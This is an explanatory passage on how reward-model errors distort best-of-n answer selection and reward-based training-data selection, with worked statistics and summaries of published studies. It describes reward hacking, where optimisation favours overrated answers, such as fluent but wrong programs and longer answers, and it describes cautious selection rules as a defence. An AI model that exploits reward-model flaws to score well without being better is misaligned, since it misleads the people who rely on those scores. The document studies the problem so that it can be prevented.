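An answer can rank first because it is good or because its score is too high. Usually both are partly true, so the top score overstates the answer's quality on average, even if the reward model's errors average zero across all answers. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and overpay. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same problem in decision analysis,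 which ranks options by their estimated value. It arises even among equally good answers. If there are three, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be 0.85 points too high on average.

Now suppose the answers do differ. The quality of a system's answers to a question follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and

score = true quality + error

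where the error is independent of quality and has the same standard deviation. This reward model misranks a pair only if the errors favor the worse answer, which happens half the time, and the gap in errors is larger than the gap in quality, which also happens half the time. It is therefore wrong about 25% of pairs, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 75%.

The system writes 16 answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the winning answer scores about 2.5 above the mean. Because quality and error vary equally, half of that lead comes from error on average, and the answer's true quality is about 1.25 above the mean. That is better than 89% of the system's answers,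 whereas a true quality of 2.5 would be better than 99%.

The same calculation works for other levels of accuracy. If ρ is the correlation between score and true quality, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

winner's true quality = 1.77 × ρ

winner's score = 1.77 / ρ

| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 5.7 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 3.0 | 1.04 |
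| 75% | 0.71 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.9 | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

A reward model that identifies the better of two answers 60% of the time gains about 0.55 standard deviations in quality by choosing from 16 answers, compared with 1.77 for a perfect judge. A perfect judge would gain about 0.55 by choosing between only two. The winner's score is also about ten times its true quality, because choosing the highest score favors answers that the model overrated.

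On long answers, most reward models match 57% to 74% of human choices. They may judge true quality more accurately than this, because people disagree with each other. They may also be less accurate in best-of-n selection, where the candidates all come from one system and are harder to tell apart.

In the 75% example, halving every score would make the winner's score correct on average. But the same answer would still win, so users would be no better off. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested this kind of correction on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. The errors in this case come from having few test questions. With 16 questions, the winners' measured advantages over the other candidates were about five percentage points too high on average, and shrinking them brought the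 average within 0.6 points of the true average.

Over whole runs with 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Measuring the improvement on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the bias on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### Expected quality as an average over ranks

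Real errors may not follow a bell curve, and they may depend on how good the answer is. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse best-of-n selection with a formula that does not need either assumption. Sort all the answers a system might write to a question by score, and let u be the share that score lower than a given answer, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that rank. The expected quality of the selected answer is

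V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du

An answer at rank u wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so the formula multiplies this probability by n. The winner's expected quality is therefore an average of quality over all ranks, with more weight on the top ranks as n grows. The top 1% of ranks gets 4% of the weight at n = 4, 15% at n = 16 and 47% at n = 64.

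For a fixed pool of K answers, the weight on the answer ranked j from the bottom is C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take four answers with true qualities of 2, 5, 9 and 6 out of 10, in order from the lowest score to the highest. A random choice averages 5.5. The best of two averages

(0 × 2 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 6)/6 = 6.8

The best of three also averages about 6.8, but the best of four is always the top-scoring answer, which has a quality of 6. Extra candidates lower quality here because the reward model gives the second-best answer the highest score.

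The formula uses only the order of the scores, so adding a constant to them or rescaling them does not change the result. Expected quality can fall as n grows only if some higher-ranked answers are worse than lower-ranked ones. An evaluator who knows that quality rises to a single peak along the ranking can stop increasing n as soon as expected quality stops improving.

Gui and colleagues prove a general rule that as the number of candidates grows, the quality of the top-scoring answer can't change direction more often than quality does along the ranking by score. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that allows at most one change of direction, which is too strong. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 60th and 80th percentiles by score and those in the top 0.1%. The chance of selecting a good answer is 20% with one candidate, 30% with three, about 10% with 100 and nearly 100%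 with 10,000, so it changes direction twice.

### Which errors end up at the top

Suppose half of a system's answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. A score of 6 has an error of 5 if the answer is good and 6 if it is bad. The probability that the answer is good depends on how much rarer an error of 6 is than an error of 5.

If errors are Gaussian, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 6 is about 245 times rarer than an error of 5, so the answer is almost certainly good. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common, an error of 6 may still be about half as common as an error of 5. The table shows the chance that an answer is good under three kinds of error. Laplace errors fall between the other two, and each extra point makes them rarer by the same factor. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's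 t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 73% | 55% |

As the number of candidates, n, grows, the winning score rises, so the selected answer's expected quality is found further down the table. With Gaussian errors, the selected answer keeps improving, although each improvement takes many more candidates than the last. With Laplace errors, the benefit levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the selected answer is eventually no better than a random one, because a very high score is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues calculated that the best n in this heavy-tailed example is 11.

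A few greatly inflated scores have the same effect once there are enough candidates, even if the other errors are moderate. If one answer in 1,000 gets such a score, a user who selects from 16 candidates will encounter one on 1.6% of questions, but with 1,000 candidates this rises to 63%. Good results in a test with 32 candidates therefore don't show that selecting from 1,000 is safe.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, reinforcement learning can produce a system with arbitrarily high scores whose answers are no better than before training, even with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. But the reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors.

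Even Gaussian errors can make selection worse than chance if they are larger for bad answers. In the example above, let the scores of good answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of bad answers a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The reward model still scores the good answer higher in 67% of pairs with one good and one bad answer. But scores above about 2.9 are more likely to belong to bad answers, and selection from many candidates finds those scores:

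| Candidates (n) | Chance that the selected answer is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 16 | 40% |
| 64 | 16% |

This pattern is plausible for long answers because, while obviously bad answers score low, others that are fluent, detailed and wrong may score very high. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, a reward model with 83% pairwise accuracy gave its best results at n = 32 and much worse ones at n = 512.

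### Tests on answers with a known result

Gui and colleagues looked for such declines in the pools of answers that Frick and colleagues released with PPE. Each pool contains 32 answers that one of four chatbots gave to a single prompt. The prompts cover five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming and following precise instructions. A program can check every answer. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on each task, for a total of 65 combinations.

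For each combination, the researchers compared the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt with the average of all 32. The top four were correct less often than average in only six combinations, all on the programming task. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, any selection lowered correctness, which at n = 32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points below that of a random choice.

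The wrong programs that scored highest were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation. How often top-scoring programs were correct also depended on which chatbot had written them. The programs that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B had written them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku had.

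Ordinary pairwise accuracy would have predicted these failures nearly as well. It was between 39% and 54% in the six failing combinations, so these reward models performed near or below chance. That is fairly reassuring about reward models that are clearly better than chance, at least for up to 32 candidates. The reward models and chatbots date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

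Good results on mathematics problems are less reassuring about long-form answers. On a mathematics problem, every correct result counts as equally good, so the reward model only has to find one of them. A long explanation can be correct but incomplete, or complete but hard to follow, so the reward model also has to distinguish between acceptable answers. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) suspect that right-or-wrong marking hides weaknesses of best-of-n selection for this reason. They expect finer measures, such as whether every step of a proof is correct, to give different results.

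Long-form answers also lack an answer key that would reveal traits that raise the score without improving the answer. When Li and colleagues trained a system against a general reward model, an LLM judge rated its long answers more favorably than human raters did, and the human raters found them wordy. That study used the reward model for training rather than for selecting answers, but an evaluator who checks selected answers with an LLM judge could miss a similar decline in quality. The most direct evidence on long answers still comes from WebGPT, where one reward model's scores predicted human votes accurately for n up to 64.

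### Accuracy among the best answers

Selection depends mostly on the top of the ranking, so mistakes there should matter most. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how different mistakes affect a system trained on the scores. A reward model that ranked the best answers in reverse order did little harm under mild training, but performance collapsed as training moved the system further from its starting point. If the reward model ranked the best 10% of answers correctly, results were close to optimal after moderate training, even when it misjudged the rest. If it ranked about the best 40% correctly, results were close to optimal throughout.

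The rank formula gives a similar result for best-of-n selection. Suppose one reward model ranks every answer correctly except that it reverses the order of the best 10%. Another ranks the best 10% correctly and above the rest, but reverses the order of the other 90%. The first has a pairwise accuracy of 99% and the second 19%. The table shows the average quality of the selected answer, as a percentile of the system's answers:

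| Candidates (n) | Best 10% reversed (99% accurate) | Other 90% reversed (19% accurate) | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 45 | 80 |
| 16 | 92 | 79 | 94 |
| 64 | 92 | 98 | 98 |

With four candidates, the 19% accurate model does worse than random choice, because often none of the candidates is among the best 10% of answers. With 64 candidates, at least one almost always is, and the 19% accurate model beats the 99% accurate one. No real reward model is likely to behave like either of these, but they show why accuracy averaged over all pairs can be misleading when there are many candidates.

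Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on checklists. GPT-4.1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, then refined it by looking for differences between two answers from stronger models. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of a finished chatbot from the same family, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Pairs used to refine the checklist | General prompts | Medical prompts |
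|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| One pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| One pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Four pairs of excellent answers | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| Four pairs of excellent, varied answers | 39.7% | 34.4% |

GPT-4.1 wrote the checklists and judged the results, which probably favored the refined versions. But the model's score on HealthBench, which uses marking criteria from medical experts, also rose from 0.30 with the original checklists to 0.35 with the most refined ones.

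A team with few human comparisons could use some of them on pairs of strong answers. It could also test how well the reward model selects answers by sampling 16 or 32 answers to each question and having people compare the highest-scoring one with a random one from the same pool. If people don't clearly prefer the top-scoring answer, high pairwise accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence that the model can select good answers.

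### Cautious selection rules

Soft best-of-n selection chooses an answer at random, favoring high scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Each candidate's probability is proportional to e^(λ × score), so a smaller λ makes the choice more random. Suppose the candidates are the two jellyfish answers, with scores of 0.9 and 2.1, and a muddled answer that the reward model has mistakenly scored at 6.0. With λ = 1, the muddled answer still has a 97% chance of selection because the exponential function magnifies its lead.

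Huang and colleagues' rule, InferenceTimePessimism, makes the probability rise in a straight line with the score:

probability ∝ max(0, score − threshold)/β

The rule sets the threshold from the candidates' scores, and a larger β makes the rule more cautious. With β = 3, the threshold in this example is 0, and the muddled answer's chance of selection falls to 67%. The rule can't distinguish a mistaken 6.0 from a correct one, so it would reduce an excellent answer's chance of selection by the same amount.

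Huang and colleagues proved that with any fixed β, the cautious rule keeps quality above a certain floor however many candidates there are, which is not true of best-of-n selection. They tested both methods on school mathematics problems with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and up to 8,192 candidates. With a weak reward model, best-of-n selection reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-n and 12.4% for the cautious rule. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the cautious rule, because they reported its results for the best value of β but did not tune n for best-of-n selection.

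Caution therefore helps when the reward model is poor but can slightly reduce answer quality when it is good. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) aims to set the right amount of caution for each prompt by moving between soft best-of-n selection and the straight-line rule, depending on how the highest scores are spread. As n rose to 1,024 in the paper's tests, best-of-n results improved and then declined, while the straight-line rule stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher quality than the straight-line rule and did not decline. The pattern was the same on general chatbot requests, but there another reward model stood in for human judgement.

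The adaptive method has two drawbacks for small-scale use. Hsu and colleagues warn that its estimate of the spread is unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates. The method also uses only the scores, and the same spread of scores can come from excellent answers or from overrated ones. Gui and colleagues found that a simple measure of score spread was worse than chance at predicting where their reward models would fail, although they did not test Hsu and colleagues' method.

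The alternative is to set the amount of caution using answers of known quality. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune uses such answers to find the best n, or the best λ for soft selection. Gui and colleagues used a simpler rule. They checked on half of their data whether the top-scoring answers were worse than average and, if so, capped n at the value that had worked best. On the other half, the cap raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points in the six failing combinations, as did soft selection tuned on the same data. For long answers, either method requires people to judge answers from the system in question.

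### Pessimistic reward models

Another option is to change the reward model so that it gives lower scores to answers it has little evidence about. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this after ordinary training:

1. The system writes several answers to each prompt, and the current reward model picks the one with the highest score.
2. Training lowers that answer's score relative to the score of a reference answer.
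3. The same training step penalizes the reward model if it stops agreeing with the human comparisons.
4. The process repeats with the updated reward model, which may now pick different answers.

Under a pessimistic reward model, an answer can keep a high score only if the human comparisons support it. Xu and colleagues tested this method on summaries of Reddit posts. Best-of-n selection produced summaries that beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic one. The researchers also used the pessimistic model for reinforcement learning without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the results generally matched or beat those of current methods.

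The summaries were much shorter than most long-form answers. The method also relies on the comparisons to keep the reward model from marking down good answers. With only a few hundred comparisons, many good answers will have little protection, and the model may lower their scores along with those of the overrated ones.

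## Choosing training data by reward score

Developers use reward scores to pick the best of several new answers to train on, to filter existing datasets, and to build pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A reward model that is good enough for one of these uses may fail at another, because each involves comparing a different set of answers.

### Training on the best of several answers

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer runs best-of-n selection on a set of prompts and trains the language model on the selected answers. They may then repeat the process with the fine-tuned model.

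Training lowers the average over all prompts of

−ln P(kept answer | prompt)

where P is the probability that the language model gives to the answer. The formula contains neither the scores nor the discarded answers, so the procedure needs only the order of the answers to each question. This makes it the least demanding way to use a reward model for training.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a Skywork reward model to pick the highest-scoring of five answers to each of 41,633 prompts, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on those answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a system's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 12.7% to 35.8%. With only 4,603 prompts from another source, the win rate rose to 18.7%, and the model became slightly worse at following precise instructions.

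The reward model may account for only part of the improvement. The answers came from other sources, including other language models, so the Llama model could have improved just by imitating answers better than its own. Training on a randomly chosen answer from the five would have separated the two effects, but the comparison did not include this.

### One cut-off for many questions

To filter a dataset, a developer scores every answer, discards those below a cut-off and trains on the rest. Most such datasets have one answer per question, so the filter compares answers to different questions, even though each question's scores are shifted by their own arbitrary constant.

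Suppose the dataset contains the two jellyfish answers, with scores of 2.1 and 0.9, and two answers about why the sky is blue, with scores of 3.0 and 2.4. A cut-off of 2.2 keeps both sky answers and neither jellyfish answer, even if the second sky answer is poor. With a different constant for the jellyfish question, Answer B would pass.

The constant added to all of a question's scores can affect selection across a whole dataset. Suppose these constants vary as much between questions as scores vary among answers to one question, and the developer keeps the top 10% of answers overall. The developer then keeps 21% of the answers to a question whose constant is one standard deviation above average, but only 0.25% if the constant is one standard deviation below. Selection therefore depends largely on the question. With a reward model that has 75% pairwise accuracy, the kept answers are on average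 0.88 standard deviations better than the average answer to the same question. Keeping the highest-scoring 10% of answers to each question would raise this to 1.24.

*MoDS* (Du, Zong and Zhang, 2023) is an early example of such a filter. It scored 214,526 instruction-answer pairs with a DeBERTa reward model and kept those above 1.0. For the smaller Alpaca dataset, the cut-off was zero, which has no special meaning for such a model. In the paper's examples, a one-sentence definition of economics scored 6.44, and a reply that 2³ + 3² equals 11 scored −3.09. The arithmetic is wrong, so a low score is fair, but it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the answers rather than the questions.

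Du and colleagues next chose a varied subset of the remaining examples and trained a first model on it. They scored this model's answers with the same reward model and drew further training examples from the questions that scored below a second cut-off, on the theory that the model needed more training on them. But a question with a low constant can score below the cut-off even if the model answered it well, so the constants can distort this step too, by bringing in questions.

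The repair is to rank each answer against other answers to the same question:

1. A language model writes eight new answers to each question in the dataset.
2. The reward model scores these and the dataset's own answer.
3. The developer records what share of the new answers the dataset's answer outscored.
4. The filter uses this share instead of the raw score.

An answer that outscores seven of the eight new answers gets 88%, whatever constant is added to all the scores for that question. A similar measure subtracts the new answers' average score from the answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the new answers' scores. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure, with a separate average and standard deviation for each prompt.

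If all eight new answers to a hard question are wrong, ranking will still put one of them first. Ranks also don't indicate which questions are worth training on, so the developer has to decide that separately, for example by setting a quota for each topic.

A single cut-off is easier to defend with grades, which are meant to mean the same thing on every question. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese language models whose developers filtered training examples with an LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b. They kept an example only if it got five out of five for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. This kind of filter still depends on the judge grading consistently.

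### How selective to be

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 training examples and the scores, corrected for each question's constant, follow a bell curve. From a pool of 2,000 the developer keeps the top half, and from a pool of 50,000 the top 2%. If z is the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean, the average score of the kept answers rises by

e^(−z²/2) / (√(2π) × share kept)

standard deviations. This comes to 0.8 for the top half and 2.4 for the top 2%, so a pool 25 times larger triples the gain in score.

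True quality rises by less, because high scores are partly luck. The gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by the correlation between the two. The same rule applies to any other trait that is correlated with the score, including length. The table assumes a correlation of 0.4 between score and length, and gives every change in standard deviations:

| Share kept | Score | Quality, if 75% accurate | Quality, if 60% accurate | Length |
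|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| 10% | +1.8 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| 2% | +2.4 | +1.7 | +0.7 | +1.0 |

Selecting answers with the less accurate reward model changes their length more than their quality. If the answers in the pool average 150 words with a standard deviation of 60, the top 10% by reward score are 42 words longer on average than the pool, and a model trained on them will probably write longer answers too.

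Some of this extra length may be justified. If length had a correlation of 0.2 with true quality, the answers kept by a perfect judge would also be 0.35 standard deviations longer than average, which is half the increase. A developer can hold length steady by sorting the answers into bands of similar length and keeping the top 10% of each band, but this also removes any justified increase.

A specialist team with 500 questions and one answer to each can't be very selective, because the top 2% would be only ten examples. Sampling more answers to each question gives the team more answers to choose from while keeping every question.

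### Does it beat a random choice?

Filtering by reward score is worth the effort only if the result is better than a random sample of the same size from the same pool. Scores often rise with length, so picking the longest answers is a second useful baseline.

Du and colleagues mostly compared their selection with the full dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, a model trained on 2,000 selected Alpaca examples won 644 of 1,030 comparisons against a model trained on all 52,002 and lost 151. But the full dataset was easy to beat even without a reward model. In the same test, a model trained on about 2,600 examples selected by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how much the question helps a language model predict the answer, won 618 comparisons and lost 174. When Du and colleagues compared their selection with random selection, they drew both sets from examples that had already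 passed the reward filter, so the test didn't measure the filter's contribution.

Selecting answers by length alone also worked well on this dataset. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) found that training on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca produced a better model, according to LLM judges, than training on about 9,000 examples that ChatGPT had graded highly. The judges' tendency to favor longer answers may explain some of the advantage. Both studies used models and datasets from 2023, so they are now mainly useful as a warning about weak baselines.

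*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports a fairer test. Its developers used a public reward model, ArmoRM, to filter four of their largest datasets, then compared the highest-scoring examples with random subsets of the same size, such as 20,000 of each. Filtering was highly effective on some datasets and less so on others. They therefore used a trial run to choose a separate cut-off for each dataset and to decide whether to include the filtered data at all. However, they were training an LLM judge, and good data for a judge may not be good for a model that writes explanations.

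The largest study of random selection is that of Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They selected 10,000 examples from pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million, trained Llama 2 7B on them, and ran seven tests. Many published selection methods did worse than random choice. None of the methods used reward-model scores, so the study is not direct evidence against them, but it does show how a selection score can fail. The table gives results for four of the methods, with the smaller pool first:

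| Method | Average of seven tests | AlpacaEval only |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2, then 41.1 | 33.2, then 29.0 |
| Text the model finds most surprising | 34.2, then 30.4 | 4.3, then 2.5 |
| IFD | 38.7, then 35.8 | 45.9, then 44.6 |
| Similarity to examples of the target task | 46.4, then 50.5 | 42.3, then 53.5 |

IFD, which had nearly matched Du and colleagues' method in 2023, did worse than random selection on average, and the gap was wider with the larger pool. Selecting 10,000 examples keeps 5% of the smaller pool but only 0.17% of the larger one, and such extreme selection magnifies any flaw in a score. But IFD clearly beat random selection on AlpacaEval, the only one of the seven tests with open-ended answers. A filter can therefore help a model that writes explanations while making it worse at other tasks.

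The only method that did well everywhere picked examples similar to a few dozen or a few hundred samples of the target task. A specialist team usually has such samples, and may gain more by choosing relevant questions than by choosing examples with high reward scores.

### Building preferred and rejected pairs

Pairs let a language model learn from bad answers as well as good ones. The procedure that Liu and colleagues describe for LLM-jp-4 is a recent example:

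1. The language model writes four answers to a prompt.
2. An LLM judge grades each for helpfulness from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-graded answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-graded becomes the rejected one.
4. The developers keep the pair only if the best grade is above 6 and the gap is at least 2.
5. They drop the pair if one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.
6. The language model trains on the remaining pairs with DPO.

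With a scalar reward model, the minimum gap would still make sense, because the question's constant cancels. The minimum grade would not.

The length limit keeps the jellyfish pair, since 110 words is 1.3 times 85. It would drop a pair with Answer B and a complete 170-word explanation, even if every extra word were useful. The longer answer could still win most of the remaining pairs, so a developer should count how often it does.

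DPO has a loss of the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, but it replaces the reward model's score with one calculated from the language model's own probabilities:

implicit score = β × ln(P(answer) in the model being trained / P(answer) in the starting model)

loss = −log σ(implicit score of preferred − implicit score of rejected)

The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The reward model's scores are used only to determine which answer is preferred.

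#### Choosing the rejected answer

Taking the best and worst answers seems the natural choice, but it works less well as the number of answers grows. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs scored by ArmoRM. With five answers per prompt, the best and worst gave a length-adjusted win rate of 45.2% on AlpacaEval 2. With 20 answers it was 46.9%, with 60 it was 43.0%, and with 400 it was 42.0%. The researchers then kept the best of 400 as the preferred answer and varied the rejected one:

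| Score of the rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing a rejected answer with a reward score two standard deviations below the mean. Scores from there up to the mean worked about equally well, and only the extremes did badly.

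Two answers from the top of the range have similar scores, so the reward model may rank them in the wrong order. If its overall pairwise accuracy is 75% and its errors follow a bell curve, it misorders 24% of pairs whose scores are one standard deviation apart, but only 0.2% of pairs whose scores are four standard deviations apart.

The problem with the lowest-scoring answer is harder to explain. Training loss was lowest on these pairs, so Xiao and colleagues suspected overfitting. The worst of 400 answers may also have an unusual fault, such as breaking off halfway, and it is of little use to train the model to avoid a fault it almost never makes. Xiao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, but it is weaker because it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which doesn't contain them.

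The practical method takes the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected one and the highest-scoring of all n answers as the preferred one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well within the range that worked. Results generally improved as n rose from 5 to 200, although the gains became smaller and one model declined slightly at the end. A second reward model, from the Skywork series, gave a similar pattern.

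#### The quality of the preferred answer

Pan and colleagues sorted the five answers to each prompt by reward score and trained on different pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With the best answer as preferred and the worst as rejected, the win rate was 36.5%. Using the second-best answer as the rejected one instead reduced the win rate by only 2.9 points, while keeping the worst as rejected and using the second-worst as preferred reduced it by 10.7 points.

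Changing one answer also changes the gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues ran further tests to separate these effects. Raising the quality of the preferred answers while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same preferred answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

The results are compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding about bad rejected answers, since Pan and colleagues' worst answer was the lowest-scoring of five, not hundreds. Both studies suggest improving the preferred answer, either by sampling more candidates or by getting some from a stronger model. In another of Pan and colleagues' tests, the language model supplied the rejected answers itself during training. The result was 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from ordinary training on the preferred answers alone, so a team without good rejected answers may lose little by leaving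 them out.

All of these win rates come from LLM judges, not from people.

### Which existing pairs to keep

Public datasets contain hundreds of thousands of pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labeled by a person or language model. A developer can score both answers with a reward model and check whether the one labeled better gets the higher score. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that the scores matched the labels for only 70% to 80% of pairs in four widely used datasets.

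The other 20% to 30% could all be labelled correctly, because most reward models disagree with people about long answers about that often or more. Djuhera and colleagues concluded that filtering on reward scores alone was not enough. They selected data using the scores, ratings of each prompt's quality and the type of task. The resulting mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and outperformed it on key benchmarks.

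Two other studies compared selected data with randomly chosen data and reached nearly opposite recommendations. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest score gap between the two answers. They measured the gap with the implicit scores of a model already trained with DPO, not with a separate reward model. They argue that the model learns most from pairs whose answers it scores similarly, because those pairs produce larger gradients.

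On four datasets, models trained on these pairs had win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than models trained on a random 10%. With 805 test questions, each difference is about one standard error, but all four were in the same direction. Three other selection methods beat random choice in only three of twelve comparisons.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, kept pairs on which reward models agreed with the label. In their data, each label reflected only one aspect of quality. They trained a small reward model for each aspect and kept the pairs whose labels the models for the other aspects supported most strongly. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset:

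| Training pairs | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| All | 21.1% |
| Random 30% | 19.6% |
| 30% chosen by one reward model's agreement | 23.3% |
| 30% chosen by separate reward models | 26.1% |

This is the clearest evidence here that choosing data by reward score can beat choosing it at random. Training on the pairs with the least support made the model worse than it was before training. The method also worked less well without Zhang and colleagues' correction for length bias, which balanced the reward models' training pairs and added a length penalty.

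The two recommendations conflict more than they appear to. Qi and colleagues rank gaps from the most negative upward, and a negative gap means the selecting model scores the rejected answer higher. If that model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, the selected 10% will contain only pairs whose labels it disagrees with. Their theory assumes that gaps are not negative, so it doesn't explain why such pairs should help.

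The reliability of the labels may account for the difference. When a pair's label contradicts the model's scores, the model can learn something new from the pair if the label is right, but learns a mistake if it is wrong. Labels that cover only one aspect of quality often conflict with overall quality, so removing doubtful pairs should help more in Zhang and colleagues' data. When they increased the share of conflicting labels, results fell sharply with training on all the pairs but only slightly with their selection. Pairs with small score gaps are also more useful when the labels come from an independent source. If the reward model's own scores supplied the label, a small gap mostly means that the label is unreliable.

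A specialist team could have an expert recheck 50 of the pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the label. If the expert upholds most of the labels, the team should keep those pairs.

### Judging a model with the score that chose its data

Measuring a language model's improvement with the same reward model that chose its training data is circular. The language model has learned to produce whatever that reward model scores highly, so its scores will rise whether or not its answers are better.

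Suppose a developer keeps the best of 16 answers to each prompt, and training succeeds so well that the new model's ordinary answers are just like the kept ones. By the reward model's scores, the new model beats the old one 94% of the time. This figure is simply 16/17, the chance that the highest of 16 scores also exceeds one more random score, so it doesn't depend on how good the reward model is. The real win rate does:

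| Pairwise accuracy of the reward model | Win rate by its own scores | Win rate by true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 94% | 83% |
| 60% | 94% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 50% |

The last row could describe a reward model that measures only length, on questions where length is unrelated to quality. The new model would write longer answers and appear to have improved greatly.

Using another judge helps only if it has different biases. A second reward model from the same base model may overrate the same answers. If a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels chose the data, GPT-4 is not an independent judge of that data. In LLM-jp-4's supervised training data, gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the answers that it then graded, so any fault it can't detect would have passed the filter. GPT-5.4 judged the finished models' conversations, but OpenAI developed both judges, and they may share some preferences.

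A team can check its selection as follows:

1. Before selecting anything, it sets aside 1,000 test questions that appear in neither the training pool nor the reward model's training data.
2. It trains one model on the selected data, another on a random selection of the same size from the same pool, and a third on a random selection with the same distribution of lengths. Under rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the random selection is one random answer to each prompt.
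3. A judge from a different developer, which played no part in choosing the data, compares the models' answers to all the test questions. It sees each pair in both orders.
4. People compare the answers to a random 100 of the questions without knowing which model wrote which.
5. The team combines the two sets of verdicts with prediction-powered inference and reports the average length of each model's answers.

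One hundred human verdicts are enough to detect a large improvement but not a win rate of 55%, so a team that needs to detect smaller gains has to collect more. It should also repeat the training on several random selections of data, as Ivison and colleagues did with three, because any one selection may be unusually good or bad.

If the selected data produce a better model than the ordinary random selection does, but not a better one than the length-matched selection does, the reward model probably contributed little more than a preference for longer answers. If the independent judge favors the selected data but people are evenly divided, the judge may share the reward model's biases, and the team should collect more human verdicts before relying on either.
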